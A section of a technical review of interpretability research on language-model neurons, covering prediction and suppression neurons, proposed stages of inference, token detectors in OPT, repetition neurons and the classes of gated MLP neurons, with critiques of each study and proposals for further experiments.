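The share of prediction neurons peaks roughly 85% of the way through the layers, around layer 20 of 24 in GPT-2 medium, and falls over the last 10%. Lad and colleagues compared the model's final prediction with intermediate predictions from the logit lens, which applies the final unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier layer, as though the model stopped there. The gap between the two closed quickly where prediction neurons were becoming more common. It kept closing in the last layers, sometimes even faster, while their share fell. This fits a handover from prediction to suppression,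 but it is a correlation across layers and doesn't test what either type of neuron does.

In the best-performing Phi models, prediction neurons make up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%, presumably in the layers where each type is most common. These densities are five to eight times those in GPT-2 and three to seven times those in Pythia. Phi-1, an earlier model in the family, has fewer prediction neurons, and its intermediate predictions approach the final one more gradually.

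Three Phi models are weak evidence that better models have more of these neurons, and Lad and colleagues say that they didn't isolate the causes of differences between models. Part of the difference could also come from the unembedding. If a group of tokens has similar rows, any neuron that affects one of them will affect the whole group, which could push many neurons over the kurtosis cut-off. Comparing across papers is even riskier because cut-offs differ. Under Gerstner and Schütze's much stricter cut-off, prediction and suppression neurons together made up less than 0.5% of the neurons in OLMo-7B.

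### Four proposed stages of inference

*Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the NeurIPS version of the study, divides the layers into four stages and offers a hypothesis about what happens in each.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention in early layers concentrates on nearby tokens |
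| Feature engineering | Work out what the words mean in context | Classifiers distinguish word senses best from the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn this information into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons multiply and intermediate predictions approach the final one |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and finalise the prediction | Suppression neurons multiply and MLP outputs grow larger |

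The hypothesis grew out of experiments that deleted single layers, by setting their output to zero, or swapped two neighbouring layers. The experiments covered every depth in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Deleting or moving the first layer severely damaged the models, and changes near the end were also harmful, but changes to the layers in between had little effect. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

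The third stage should show this tolerance if many neurons in several layers contribute to the same prediction, because losing one layer would then remove only some of the contributions. But much of the second stage is tolerant too, so the experiments can't show where feature engineering ends and ensembling begins. They also can't distinguish redundancy from the simpler possibility that each middle layer makes only a small change.

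The evidence for the last stage is weaker. Deleting the final layer does damage, but deleting a final layer with no suppression neurons could do as much, because no later layer is left to compensate and the outputs of late MLP layers are unusually large. Deletion also removes the layer's attention and its prediction neurons along with its suppression neurons. Swapping the last two layers made some models' next-token predictions extremely uncertain, while the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same.

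Lad and colleagues tested sharpening more directly by running each layer in a five-layer block twice in a row. Layers 5 to 7, for example, would run as 5-5-6-6-7-7. Repeating blocks from the second half of the model lowered the entropy of the prediction, concentrating probability on fewer tokens. Repeating layers at about 80% to 90% of the model's depth also improved scores on standard benchmarks.

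So late layers tend to make the prediction more definite, and some models benefit from more of this. But a block of five late layers also contains prediction neurons, which in many models are near their peak at that depth. Running the block twice could concentrate the prediction by raising likely tokens further, even if suppression played no part. Attributing the effect to suppression neurons would require repeating the layers with those neurons switched off.

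According to the paper, the boundaries between the stages are approximate, and several stages can overlap in one layer. The stages are also averages over many tokens, so the model may process any particular token differently.

### Larger models and looped models

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, find a late phase of prediction in larger models without relying on neuron counts. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 144 questions, such as which month comes five months after March. They averaged the residual stream over the questions that mention a given month, then took the difference between the averages for two months. Adding this difference at the month's position in the question shifted the answer mainly when it was added in the first two thirds of the layers.

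The researchers then did the same with averages over questions that share an answer, adding the difference at the last position in the prompt. This worked mainly in the last third of the layers. The change comes somewhat later than the midpoint, where prediction neurons start to multiply, but a gradual increase in these neurons could easily explain the delay. The experiment uses one narrow task, scored only on the logits of the 12 months. It also divides the layers into only two phases, so it supports a late stage of forming predictions but doesn't test whether a separate sharpening stage follows.

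Depth is harder to define in looped models, which run the same block of layers several times with the same weights. Each neuron has one vocabulary reading but acts at several points in the computation. A suppression neuron at the end of the block might therefore lower its tokens on every pass, including passes long before the model gives its answer.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* found that the stages often repeat within each pass. It measured how widely attention spreads across the text, how well simple classifiers can answer questions from the residual stream, and how accurate the logit lens is at each layer. These measures track broad changes in processing, not particular neurons. The study also groups all late refinement of the prediction into one stage, so it can't separate ensembling from sharpening.

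The clearest comparison is between Parcae, a looped model with 770 million parameters, and a control model of the same design trained with a single pass. Attention in Parcae changed within each pass in much the same way as it did over the control's whole depth. Ouro, another model trained with loops from the start, resembled the Llama family. Huginn, a third such model, matched no ordinary model the researchers knew of, which they attribute to its repeated normalisation of the residual stream.

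In looped models, the design determines where the final stage happens. A Llama model converted to run in loops has extra layers before and after the repeated block. These layers handle the first and last stages once each, while the block repeats the middle ones. Ouro has no such layers. In its later passes, the logit lens becomes less accurate in the first part of the block and then recovers, which suggests that the model converts an almost finished prediction back into a form that its early layers can use.

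The stages don't always persist when a model runs for more passes than it did in training. The converted Llama kept repeating the same cycle of attention patterns, whereas Ouro's cycle drifted. To test whether stability explained the difference, the researchers trained small Parcae variants in which a single number controls how much of the residual stream carries over from one pass to the next. At 0.25, the cycle stayed close to its trained form for up to 128 passes, though training used at most 16. At 1, the cycle drifted, and the model got worse at predicting text once it ran for more passes than in training.

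## When suppression neurons activate, and what that suggests they do

Output weights show which tokens a neuron lowers, but not when it lowers them. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues grouped the activations of suppression neurons by the token that came next in the text. They found that these neurons activate far more often when that token belongs to the set they lower. For example, a neuron that lowers years tends to activate just before "1970", where it makes the correct token less likely, rather than after "She opened the", where a year would be out of place.

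### Plausible but not certain

Gurnee and colleagues propose that these neurons activate when a token from the set is "plausible but not certain". After "She was born in", a year is likely, but so is a month or a place. A year is already very unlikely after "She opened the", so lowering its probability would make little difference.

A neuron can activate mostly before tokens that aren't years and still be more likely to activate before a year than before another token. Suppose years make up 0.5% of a text, and a neuron activates before 60% of the years and 2% of all other tokens. It is then 30 times as likely to activate when the next token is a year. But in a million tokens, it activates 3,000 times before a year and 19,900 times before something else, so only 13% of its activations come before a year.

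Grouping activations by the next token can't confirm the explanation, because a neuron that activates whenever a year is likely, even when it is almost certain, would produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two possibilities, one could remove the neuron, sort positions by the probability the model then gives to years, and check whether the neuron's original activation peaks in the middle of the range or keeps rising. Gurnee and colleagues didn't report this test, and they present their explanation as an intuition.

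Two neurons in OLMo-7B suggest that the pattern varies. Gerstner and Schütze describe a last-layer neuron whose output weights point away from "again" and its variants. Its strong positive activations, which lower "again", often fall on punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead". They suggest that it may stop the model from choosing "again" in place of these similar words. This fits the idea of a plausible but uncertain set, but here the correct token lies outside the set. On the word "once", where "again" really is a likely continuation, the activation is weakly negative, so the neuron raises "again" instead. (The rule that Gerstner and Schütze used to guess signs from weights would make this a prediction neuron. They were surprised by how often it activates positively.)

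The other neuron mainly raises "when", but it lowers "when" in contexts where nothing related to time is expected. This suppression of an implausible token is the weaker side of the neuron's behaviour, with a largest activation of 2.67, compared with 6.14 when it raises "when". Both descriptions rely on the neuron's weights and its most extreme activations in 20 million tokens of text, which may not represent what it usually does.

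### The ensemble hypothesis

GPT-2 medium has many prediction and suppression neurons for the same class of token. Gurnee and colleagues used this and the activation pattern to propose an "ensemble hypothesis", in which several neurons, each with some independent error, together give a more robust and better calibrated estimate of whether the next token is, for example, a year.

The argument needs three premises:

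- Many neurons raise or lower the score of the same class.
- Each neuron's activation carries some information about whether that class comes next.
- The neurons' errors are at least partly independent.

Gurnee and colleagues support the first two with vocabulary readings and activation plots for several neurons that affect the same class. They assume independence without measuring it. They also don't compare the accuracy or calibration of the combined neurons with that of a single neuron, which would test the conclusion.

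Independence matters a great deal here. If $n$ equally good estimates have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of them, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the neurons' errors are independent, averaging ten neurons cuts the variance to a tenth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 55%, and adding more neurons cannot bring it below 50%.

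Errors are likely to be correlated because all neurons in a layer compute their activations from the same residual stream. If attention hasn't brought over the word that marks "1850" as a price, every year neuron in the layer lacks that information. Gurnee and colleagues found very few neurons with nearly identical weights, which they count as some evidence for ensembling. They also list other possible reasons for apparent duplicates. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, may favour spreading a computation over several neurons, and neurons that respond alike to common features may respond differently to rare ones.

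However, neurons with different input weights can still make correlated errors. Gerstner and Schütze give a geometric example in which the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). Two neurons with those input weights would both respond to a clue in the direction (1, 1), even a misleading one. A better test would correlate the neurons' activations only among positions where a year comes next, and then only among positions where it doesn't. Across all positions, the correlation would be high just because both neurons respond to likely years.

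### Why opposing neurons need shared errors

The usual argument for ensembles also assumes that each member moves the prediction in the right direction on average. Suppression neurons violate this assumption if they activate mostly before tokens whose probability they lower.

Suppose the prediction neurons for years together add 3 to the logit of years when a year comes next and 0 when it doesn't, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The gap between the two cases is then three times the standard deviation. Now suppose the suppression neurons subtract 1.5 when a year comes next and 0 when it doesn't, with an error of the same size. The gap shrinks to 1.5, and if the two errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is 1.41, so the gap is only about 1.1 times the standard deviation. In this example, the suppression neurons make it harder to tell from the logit whether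 a year comes next.

In this example, suppression neurons would help only if their errors had a correlation above 0.875 with those of the prediction neurons, so that most of the error cancelled when one push was subtracted from the other. Neurons that correct an excessive push therefore benefit from shared errors, unlike neurons that push in the same direction, which benefit from independent ones. Gurnee and colleagues note that neurons with clear functional roles often form pairs with nearly opposite output weights. Such pairs would suit this kind of correction, but we can't tell from output weights whether their errors match.

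Suppression neurons could still be useful without making years easier to identify. If the model gives years too much probability whenever they are plausible, lowering that probability improves calibration. This is a different benefit from averaging out independent errors, and the observations in GPT-2 medium don't distinguish between the two.

### The "-ing" probes

The "-ing" experiment by Lad and colleagues, in which groups of neurons predicted the suffix better than single neurons did, comes closer to testing the ensemble hypothesis. The researchers built a data set where each example has 24 tokens of context and then a final token. Half of the examples end with an "-ing" token, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They recorded activations at the position just before the final token, where the model predicts it.

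The main text describes the 32 neurons as among the most active, while the appendix ranks neurons by their output weights. The neurons shown come from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

The classifiers were linear probes, which multiply each activation by a learned weight, add up the results and output yes or no depending on whether the total passes a threshold. The researchers ranked the neurons by the accuracy of their individual probes and then trained further probes on groups of the highest-ranked neurons.

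The best individual probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself, while groups of prediction neurons beat it. The paper shows the accuracies only in a plot, so it is hard to say by how much the groups beat the model.

The advantage of groups shows that the 32 neurons don't all make the same mistakes. But their errors needn't be independent, since averaging ten estimates helps even when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Some improvement is also unsurprising, because a probe can give a useless extra neuron a weight of zero. The study doesn't compare these groups with random neurons from the same layers, so the gain may not be specific to neurons that affect "-ing" tokens.

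The probe's better performance is not very impressive, because the model has to choose among 50,257 tokens, while the probe was trained to make a single yes-or-no prediction. The balanced data set also makes "-ing" tokens much more common than they are in ordinary text. Suppose that they make up 2% of ordinary text, and that a context contains a clue 20 times as likely to appear before an "-ing" token as before any other. With that clue, the chance of "-ing" is 95% in the balanced set but only 29% in ordinary text. A model trained on ordinary text should therefore give "-ing" a much lower probability than the probe does, even if both use the clue equally well.

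### Information without the expected effect

The probe can also use a suppression neuron differently from the model. If the neuron is active mainly before "-ing" tokens, the probe can learn a positive weight, so the neuron's activation raises the probe's score for "-ing". In the model, the same activation lowers the score for "-ing" through the neuron's output weights. So even an accurate probe doesn't show that the neuron helps the model predict "-ing". Similarly, an accurate probe on a group of these neurons doesn't show that the model's own sum of them is a good estimate, because the probe adds them up with different weights.

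Other studies have also found that neurons can carry information without having much effect on the model's output. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) identified a small set of GPT-2 neurons that a classifier needed to recognise stereotypical text. Ablating them only marginally changed the model's scores on StereoSet, a stereotype benchmark.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) sets out two ways to rank individual units inside attention heads. One sorts a unit's activations into eight bins and measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about a yes-or-no label:

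$$IG = H(Y) - \sum_b P(b)\,H(Y \mid b)$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $b$ is the bin and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The other ranking sets the unit to zero and measures how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls. According to the paper, the rankings can differ because only the second changes anything in the model.

For suppression neurons, information gain and ablation score could even have opposite signs. A neuron that activates before most years and rarely elsewhere would have high information gain. But removing it just before a year would usually raise the probability of the correct answer, so its ablation score at those positions would be negative.

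### Sharpening and flattening

Suppression can make a prediction more or less certain, depending on which tokens it affects. Suppose one class of tokens is 3 logits above the only alternative. The table treats each side as a single option and gives the prediction's entropy in bits, which is 0 when one option is certain and 1 when the two are equally likely.

| | Leading class | Rival | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
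| At the start | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0.28 |
| Leading class lowered by 1.5 | 81.8% | 18.2% | 0.69 |
| Rival lowered by 1.5 | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.09 |
| Leading class lowered by 6 | 4.7% | 95.3% | 0.28 |

Lowering the leading class a little flattens the prediction, and lowering the rival sharpens it. Lowering the leading class by 6 reverses their order but leaves the entropy unchanged, so even a large effect on the prediction may not show up in the entropy.

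There is an exact rule for small changes with any number of tokens. If $H$ is the entropy in natural logarithms and $p_w$ is the probability of token $w$, then

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \ell_w} = -p_w\left(\log p_w + H\right)$$

Lowering the token's logit $\ell_w$ therefore raises the entropy when $p_w$ is above $e^{-H}$ and lowers it when $p_w$ is below that value. The number $e^{H}$ is how many equally likely tokens would give the same entropy. If $e^{H}$ is 20, slightly lowering the logit of a token with a probability above 5% flattens the prediction, while slightly lowering that of a less likely token sharpens it. The same neuron can do either, depending on the context.

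A class with many members complicates this further, because suppressing it can make the model less confident in the class while sharpening its prediction over single tokens. Suppose 60 years each have a probability of 1% and one other token has 40%. Years are the most likely class, but each year is well below the threshold of about 4.4%. Lowering each year's logit by 1 cuts their total probability from 60% to 36% and reduces the entropy from the equivalent of 23 equally likely tokens to about 8.

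Lad and colleagues call the last of their four stages "residual sharpening", but the name fits only some of these cases. They suggest that suppression neurons may remove features that are no longer needed, make invalid tokens less likely or adjust the model's confidence. Using the logit lens, they also found that the entropy of intermediate predictions sometimes rises in Pythia's last layers, which they interpret as reducing overconfidence. "Sharpening" could still describe the removal of leftover features from the residual stream, but it is misleading as a general description of what happens to the prediction.

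The rise in Pythia isn't evidence of what suppression neurons do by themselves, either, because it also reflects the prediction neurons and attention in those layers, as well as any change in the normalisation scale.

Lower confidence doesn't always help, either. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the logit lens on about 100 examples of a character-counting task. The final MLP layer reduced the probability of the correct count by about 7.5%, compared with about 0.2% for the final layer's attention heads. The paper concludes that late layers replace a correct intermediate answer with the result of a simpler heuristic. The measurement covers the whole MLP layer, so it doesn't show whether suppression neurons are responsible.

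### No direct test of individual suppression neurons

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that selects individual suppression neurons by their output weights and then ablates or amplifies them to test what they do. Gurnee and colleagues intervened on other kinds of neuron, those that change the model's overall confidence and those that switch attention heads on or off. Nandan and colleagues removed universal neurons without separating prediction neurons from suppression neurons. Gerstner and Schütze left ablations to future work. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* classifies prediction and suppression neurons from their weights alone.

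The closest result comes from the 2026 study of a syntactic circuit, which found a small effect on verb agreement. The effect was in the expected direction for that one grammatical choice, but the study didn't test ensembling or calibration.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) offers a suitable method. It multiplied the output weights of seven to nine selected neurons by 0, 1 or 2 in two models, with 500 examples per condition and five random seeds. Switching these neurons off significantly reduced the models' accuracy as rated by a judge, while switching off random neurons from the same layers did not. One could apply this method to the neurons that suppress years, first singly and then as a group, since removing only one may change little if others also suppress them.

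The explanations imply different results for such an experiment. If the neurons improve an ensemble, switching them off should make the model worse at distinguishing contexts that lead to a year from those that don't. If they correct overconfidence, the model might distinguish these contexts as well as before, but give years more probability than their actual frequency justifies. Entropy should rise if the neurons usually sharpen the prediction, and fall if they usually flatten it.

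To test whether suppression neurons act mainly when years are plausible but uncertain, one would need to compare changes in logits. Changes in probability would be misleading, because the same small change in a logit changes the probability most when that probability is near 50%, regardless of when the neuron activates.

For a neuron in the last MLP layer, one could do much of this without rerunning the model. One can subtract the neuron's direct contribution to each logit and recalculate the probabilities, with a small correction if removing the neuron changes the normalisation scale. Comparing both sets of probabilities with the actual next tokens would show whether the neuron improves the model's predictions.

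## Neurons that push against what they detect

Suppression neurons lower the scores of possible next tokens, while other neurons push against the token the model has just read. The best-known examples of the latter are token detectors, which Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis described in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023). Each activates almost always on one to five particular input tokens and almost never on others. Token detectors lie in the first half of the network, whereas most suppression neurons are near the end, so a study of only the late layers would miss them.

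### Token detectors in OPT

Voita and colleagues studied models from Meta's OPT family with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's activation function, ReLU, turns every negative input into exactly zero, which makes it clear whether a neuron is active. Many neurons in the first half of the network were never active. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% stayed at zero throughout more than 20 million tokens of text. The researchers suggest that early layers mostly encode simple patterns, such as particular words, and that a large model has enough neurons for some to respond only to single words.

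To find these reserved neurons, they ran the models on more than 5 million tokens and applied three steps:

1. Keep the neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
2. Among those tokens, keep the ones that activate the neuron at least 95% of the times they occur.
3. Call the neuron a token detector if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its activations.

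Suppose a neuron activates 1,000 times: 600 times on "weather", 300 on "Weather", 70 on "climate" and 30 on other tokens. Three tokens cover 97% of its activations, so it passes the first step. But if "climate" occurs 700 times in the text, it activates the neuron only 10% of the time, so the second step drops "climate". The other two tokens cover only 90% of the activations, which is too few for the neuron to count as a detector.

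The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token-detecting neurons, less than half a percent of the neurons in its first 32 layers. Most detect several forms of one word. No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that earlier layers don't. Smaller models have fewer detectors. The 350-million-parameter model doesn't follow the pattern, as it has no permanently inactive neurons and its early neurons aren't specialised for a few tokens. Voita and colleagues point out that, unlike the other OPT models, it applies normalisation after attention and the MLP instead of before them.

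One detector in layer 5 responds to four spellings of "weather". Its output weights raise "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow the word, and lower "weather" itself. A detector in layer 10 responds to "school", "schools", "schooling" and similar tokens. It raises "girl", "boy" and "district", and the tokens it lowers most are all forms of "school". The detected and lowered tokens don't always match so closely. A third neuron detects "he", "him" and "himself", but the four tokens it lowers most are forms of "his".

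### What chance would give

For over 80% of the 5,351 detectors, the output weights point away from the tokens that activate them. If the output weights pointed in random directions, the share would be about 50%, with random variation of less than one percentage point.

However, 50% is the right baseline only if a score of zero is neutral. A neuron might lower most of the vocabulary slightly, in which case its own trigger would probably have a negative score too. The scores that Geva and colleagues used in 2022 have the same problem. If 70% of a typical detector's vocabulary scores were negative, about 70% of detectors would point away from their own triggers by chance. A better baseline would be how often the same detectors point away from each other's triggers, for example whether the "weather" neuron points away from "school". Voita and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

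A trigger token's rank is more convincing evidence than its sign that a neuron pushes against what it detects. A token has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of landing among the lowest ten entries of a 50,000-token reading, and forms of "school" fill the bottom of the list for the "school" neuron. But that is a chosen example, and the paper notes that other detectors' triggers aren't always at the very bottom.

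Ordinary training might also produce these negative scores without any need for the model to "remove" anything. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_w} = p_w - y_w$$

where $p_w$ is the token's probability and $y_w$ is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for every other. Training therefore pushes a wrong token down in proportion to the probability the model gave it. If the model starts out giving "school" too high a probability right after "school", a neuron that activates exactly there is a convenient place for the correction.

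### Removing a token's identity or preventing its repetition

The residual stream mainly represents the current token in the first layers, but by the last layer it has to represent a prediction of the next one. Voita and colleagues contrast two ways for the current token's identity to disappear. In implicit removal, layers gradually add other information until the token's identity is a small part of the stream, though nothing subtracts it. Suppose the stream has a component of 4 in the direction for "school", and later layers add a vector of length 20 at right angles to that direction. The component is still 4, but after normalisation it is only about 20% of the vector's length. In explicit removal, a neuron adds −3 in the "school" direction, which reduces the component from 4 to 1.

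Voita and colleagues argue that token detectors explicitly remove the current token's identity, and to their knowledge this was the first example of a mechanism specialised for removing information from the residual stream. But the sign of a neuron's output weights doesn't show how much of the identity it removes. Detectors also can't explain removal for every token, because they cover only 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of OPT's vocabulary. For the rest, either other components remove the identity or other information obscures it.

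Others have interpreted the finding differently. Gerstner and Schütze, for example, describe these neurons as token detectors that suppress repetitions. On this reading, the "school" neuron is useful because it stops the model from predicting "school" again immediately. (Both readings concern the token just read, whereas the erasure found in late MLP layers acts against a token that the model is about to predict.)

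If OPT uses the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, its weights alone can't show whether the model benefits from removing a token's leftover embedding or from lowering that token's logit. Sharing the matrix is the default in Hugging Face's *OPT* documentation, though a particular model file could override it. With a shared matrix, a token's leftover embedding raises its own logit, as in the earlier "London" example. A neuron that subtracts the embedding of "school" therefore also lowers the logit for "school", unless later layers change what the neuron wrote.

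In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, such as Pythia, "school" has an embedding $e$ and an unembedding row $u$, which can point in different directions. A neuron that removes the token's identity would mainly need a negative $w_{out}\cdot e$, while one that discourages repetition would need a negative $w_{out}\cdot u$. One could compare the two values in Pythia. But in later layers, even a strongly negative $w_{out}\cdot e$ would only suggest that the neuron removes the token's identity, because the model may by then represent that identity in another direction.

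The position of the detectors slightly favours the identity reading. More than 50 layers separate the "weather" neuron from the logits, and in the small models that Oh and colleagues trained, only about a fifth of a neuron's expected contribution remained after 12 layers. A correction to the final logits would probably survive better if the model made it later. But the current token is also easiest to recognise in the early layers, so the detectors' position isn't strong evidence.

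### An experiment that could separate them

Switching off the "school" neuron wouldn't be enough to tell the two readings apart. Both imply that "school" would become more likely as the next token, because more of its embedding would remain in the residual stream.

A better experiment would remove only the part of the neuron's output weights that points along $e$, leaving its support for "district" and "boy" intact. After the model has run, one would restore the logit for "school" to its original value without changing the other logits. If the predictions are then as good as before, the subtraction was useful mainly for preventing repetition. If they are still worse, subtracting the token's identity must have helped later layers. One could also train a classifier to recover the current token from the middle layers, to test whether the neuron makes this harder.

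Different layers mostly detect different tokens, so other layers would have few detectors for "school" that could compensate for a switched-off neuron. Neurons that don't meet the strict 95% thresholds might still compensate, so it would be sensible to switch off groups of neurons as well as single ones.

The kind of repetition measured also matters. The "school" neuron activates at the position of "school" and acts on the next token, so its direct effect can only discourage "school school". Language models rarely make that error. More often, they get stuck in a loop and repeat a whole phrase or sentence. In a loop containing "stainless steel sink", the token after "stainless" is "steel", so lowering "stainless" there does not directly break the loop. A detector could still affect loops indirectly, because attention at later positions can use the altered residual stream.

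### Neurons that cause repetition

The direct experiments on neurons and repetition study loops, and they mostly identify neurons that cause them. For *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3.2-3B and the Japanese model LLM-jp-3-1.8B. A text counted as repetitive if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They measured how much each neuron's average activation increased from the 30 tokens before the repetition began to the next 30, and called the neurons with the largest increases "repetition neurons". In every model, the last layer had the most repetition neurons, and there was a smaller peak in the middle layers.

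The researchers generated 100 new repetitive texts per model and set the repetition neurons to zero from the point where repetition began. The number of texts with repetition fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and zeroing random neurons had less effect. Adding 1 to the repetition neurons' activations in texts without repetition increased repetition. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then began copying sentences from before the intervention, so the neurons didn't simply promote the latest token. This second test is weaker evidence, because boosting random neurons also caused many repetitions and boosting repetition neurons made the model considerably worse at predicting text.

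*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that ablating repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers reduced repetition by up to 40%. Ablating those in the middle layers also reduced repetition, without much damage to the model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2026) reports that removing neurons reduced copying, and suggests that those neurons had made it harder for the model to recognise the task.

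These results show that some neurons contribute to repetition, but they provide little evidence about neurons that prevent it. Hiraoka and Inui selected only neurons whose activation rose during repetition. These might include a preventive neuron that activates in response to a loop but fails to stop it. Switching off such a neuron should increase repetition, but averaging over a large group could hide the effect. No published study appears to have switched off OPT's token detectors and checked for either kind of repetition.

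### Comparing input and output weights

Token detectors are a special case of a more general pattern, in which a neuron subtracts the direction that activates it. One can look for this without any text by comparing the neuron's input and output weights:

$$\cos(w_{in}, w_{out}) = \frac{w_{in}\cdot w_{out}}{\lVert w_{in}\rVert\,\lVert w_{out}\rVert}$$

For an ordinary neuron with one set of input weights, a positive cosine between the input and output weights means the neuron adds more of the direction it responds to, and a negative cosine means it subtracts some of it. At zero, the neuron writes something unrelated to that direction. The cosine does not show how much of the direction is left afterwards, which also depends on the activation and the length of the output weights.

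A neuron whose output weights have a moderately negative cosine with its input direction can still write mostly in other directions. If the cosine is −0.5 and the output weights have length 1, their component along the input direction is −0.5 and their component at right angles to it is 0.87. Such a neuron could lower "weather" and raise "patterns".

However, a token detector's input and output weights need not have a negative cosine similarity. Voita and colleagues compared the output weights with the unembedding of the trigger, not with the neuron's input weights. The input weights only have to separate the trigger from other tokens, which may not require them to point in the direction of its embedding. Gerstner and Schütze therefore leave open whether the OPT neurons would count as subtracting their input in this sense.

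*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) reports a median cosine of −0.36 for Pythia-160M and about −0.10 for both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Random vectors in 768 dimensions, the width of Pythia-160M, typically have cosines of about ±0.04. Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so weight tying can't be the only reason neurons push against what they detect.

The same study found no such tendency in OPT-1.3B when it measured how an MLP layer responds to what the previous layer added. This is consistent with the findings on token detectors, because those detectors are a small share of OPT's neurons and push against the input token's vector, not the previous layer's output.

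### Six classes of gated neuron

Gated MLPs complicate the comparison between input and output weights, because each neuron has two sets of input weights, $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$. Gated MLPs are now the norm in large language models, including Gemma and Qwen, according to *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026). Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons by how the output weights relate to each set of input weights, and treat a cosine between −0.5 and 0.5 as roughly zero. The sign of the cosine between $w_{gate}$ and $w_{out}$ doesn't matter, because reversing both $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ flips that sign but leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

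The table defines the six classes and gives their shares in OLMo-7B, calculated from the paper's counts. "Clearly related" means a cosine above 0.5 or below -0.5.

| Class | $w_{out}$ and $w_{in}$ | $w_{out}$ and $w_{gate}$ | What the neuron does when the gate is open | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Clearly related | Adds more of the direction it detects | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated | Adds more of the $w_{in}$ direction if the gate detects a separate condition | 34.7% |
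| Depletion | Opposed | Clearly related | Subtracts the direction it detects | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | Opposed | Unrelated | Subtracts the $w_{in}$ direction if the gate detects a separate condition | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Clearly related | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, by an amount that depends on $w_{in}$ | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Writes a direction unlike either of those it detects | 54.6% |

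A conditional depletion neuron might have a gate that detects that a verb should come next, and a $w_{in}$ that points towards "review". When the gate is active, the neuron makes "review" less likely if the stream already points towards it, and more likely if the stream points away from it. Depletion thus pulls the stream's component along a direction back towards zero, whether that component is positive or negative.

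The classes are distributed similarly across layers in all 12 models tested, which come from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The median cosine between $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write clearly along or against a direction they detect, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. Over 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. Late layers have few neurons that write this way, and those are mostly proportional change or depletion neurons. Some models, including OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons somewhat before the final layer.

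In GPT-2, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found most of the neurons with negative cosines in earlier layers. OPT's token detectors are also in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that findings from these older, ungated models may not apply to gated ones. They suggest that enrichment neurons help work out what words mean in context and that late depletion neurons remove features the prediction no longer needs, but they didn't test either idea by ablation.

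Many orthogonal output neurons belong to groups centred above or below a cosine of zero, rather than clustering around it. These neurons do some enriching or depleting but fall short of the 0.5 cut-off.

The cosine can also be zero when a neuron adds one direction it detects and subtracts another. Suppose $w_{in}$ is the sum of two unrelated directions, one for "school" and one for "weather", and $w_{out}$ is the "school" direction minus the "weather" direction. If the two directions have equal lengths, the cosine is exactly zero, although the neuron adds "school" and subtracts "weather". This could matter in practice because single neurons mix concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues split the gate weights of one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B into separate components, which responded to words about time, to negation and to programming terms for graphical interfaces.

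### Depletion and suppression are different things

A depletion neuron subtracts what it detects, whereas a suppression neuron lowers the logits of a small set of tokens, regardless of what activates it. The two groups hardly overlap in OLMo-7B. Of the 410 neurons that Gerstner and Schütze label as suppression neurons, 206 are proportional change neurons, 203 are orthogonal output neurons and only one is a depletion neuron of any kind. By contrast, 187 of the 847 unconditional depletion neurons are labelled as prediction neurons.

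These labels depend on the rule for guessing the usual sign of a neuron's activation. The rule is to assume positive activations if the gate weights and $w_{in}$ point in similar directions, and negative ones if they point in opposite directions. A depletion neuron's label therefore depends on when its gate opens. If the gate opens when the token's direction is present in the stream, the neuron lowers the token. If it opens when the stream points away from the token, the neuron brings the token back up and is labeled a prediction neuron.

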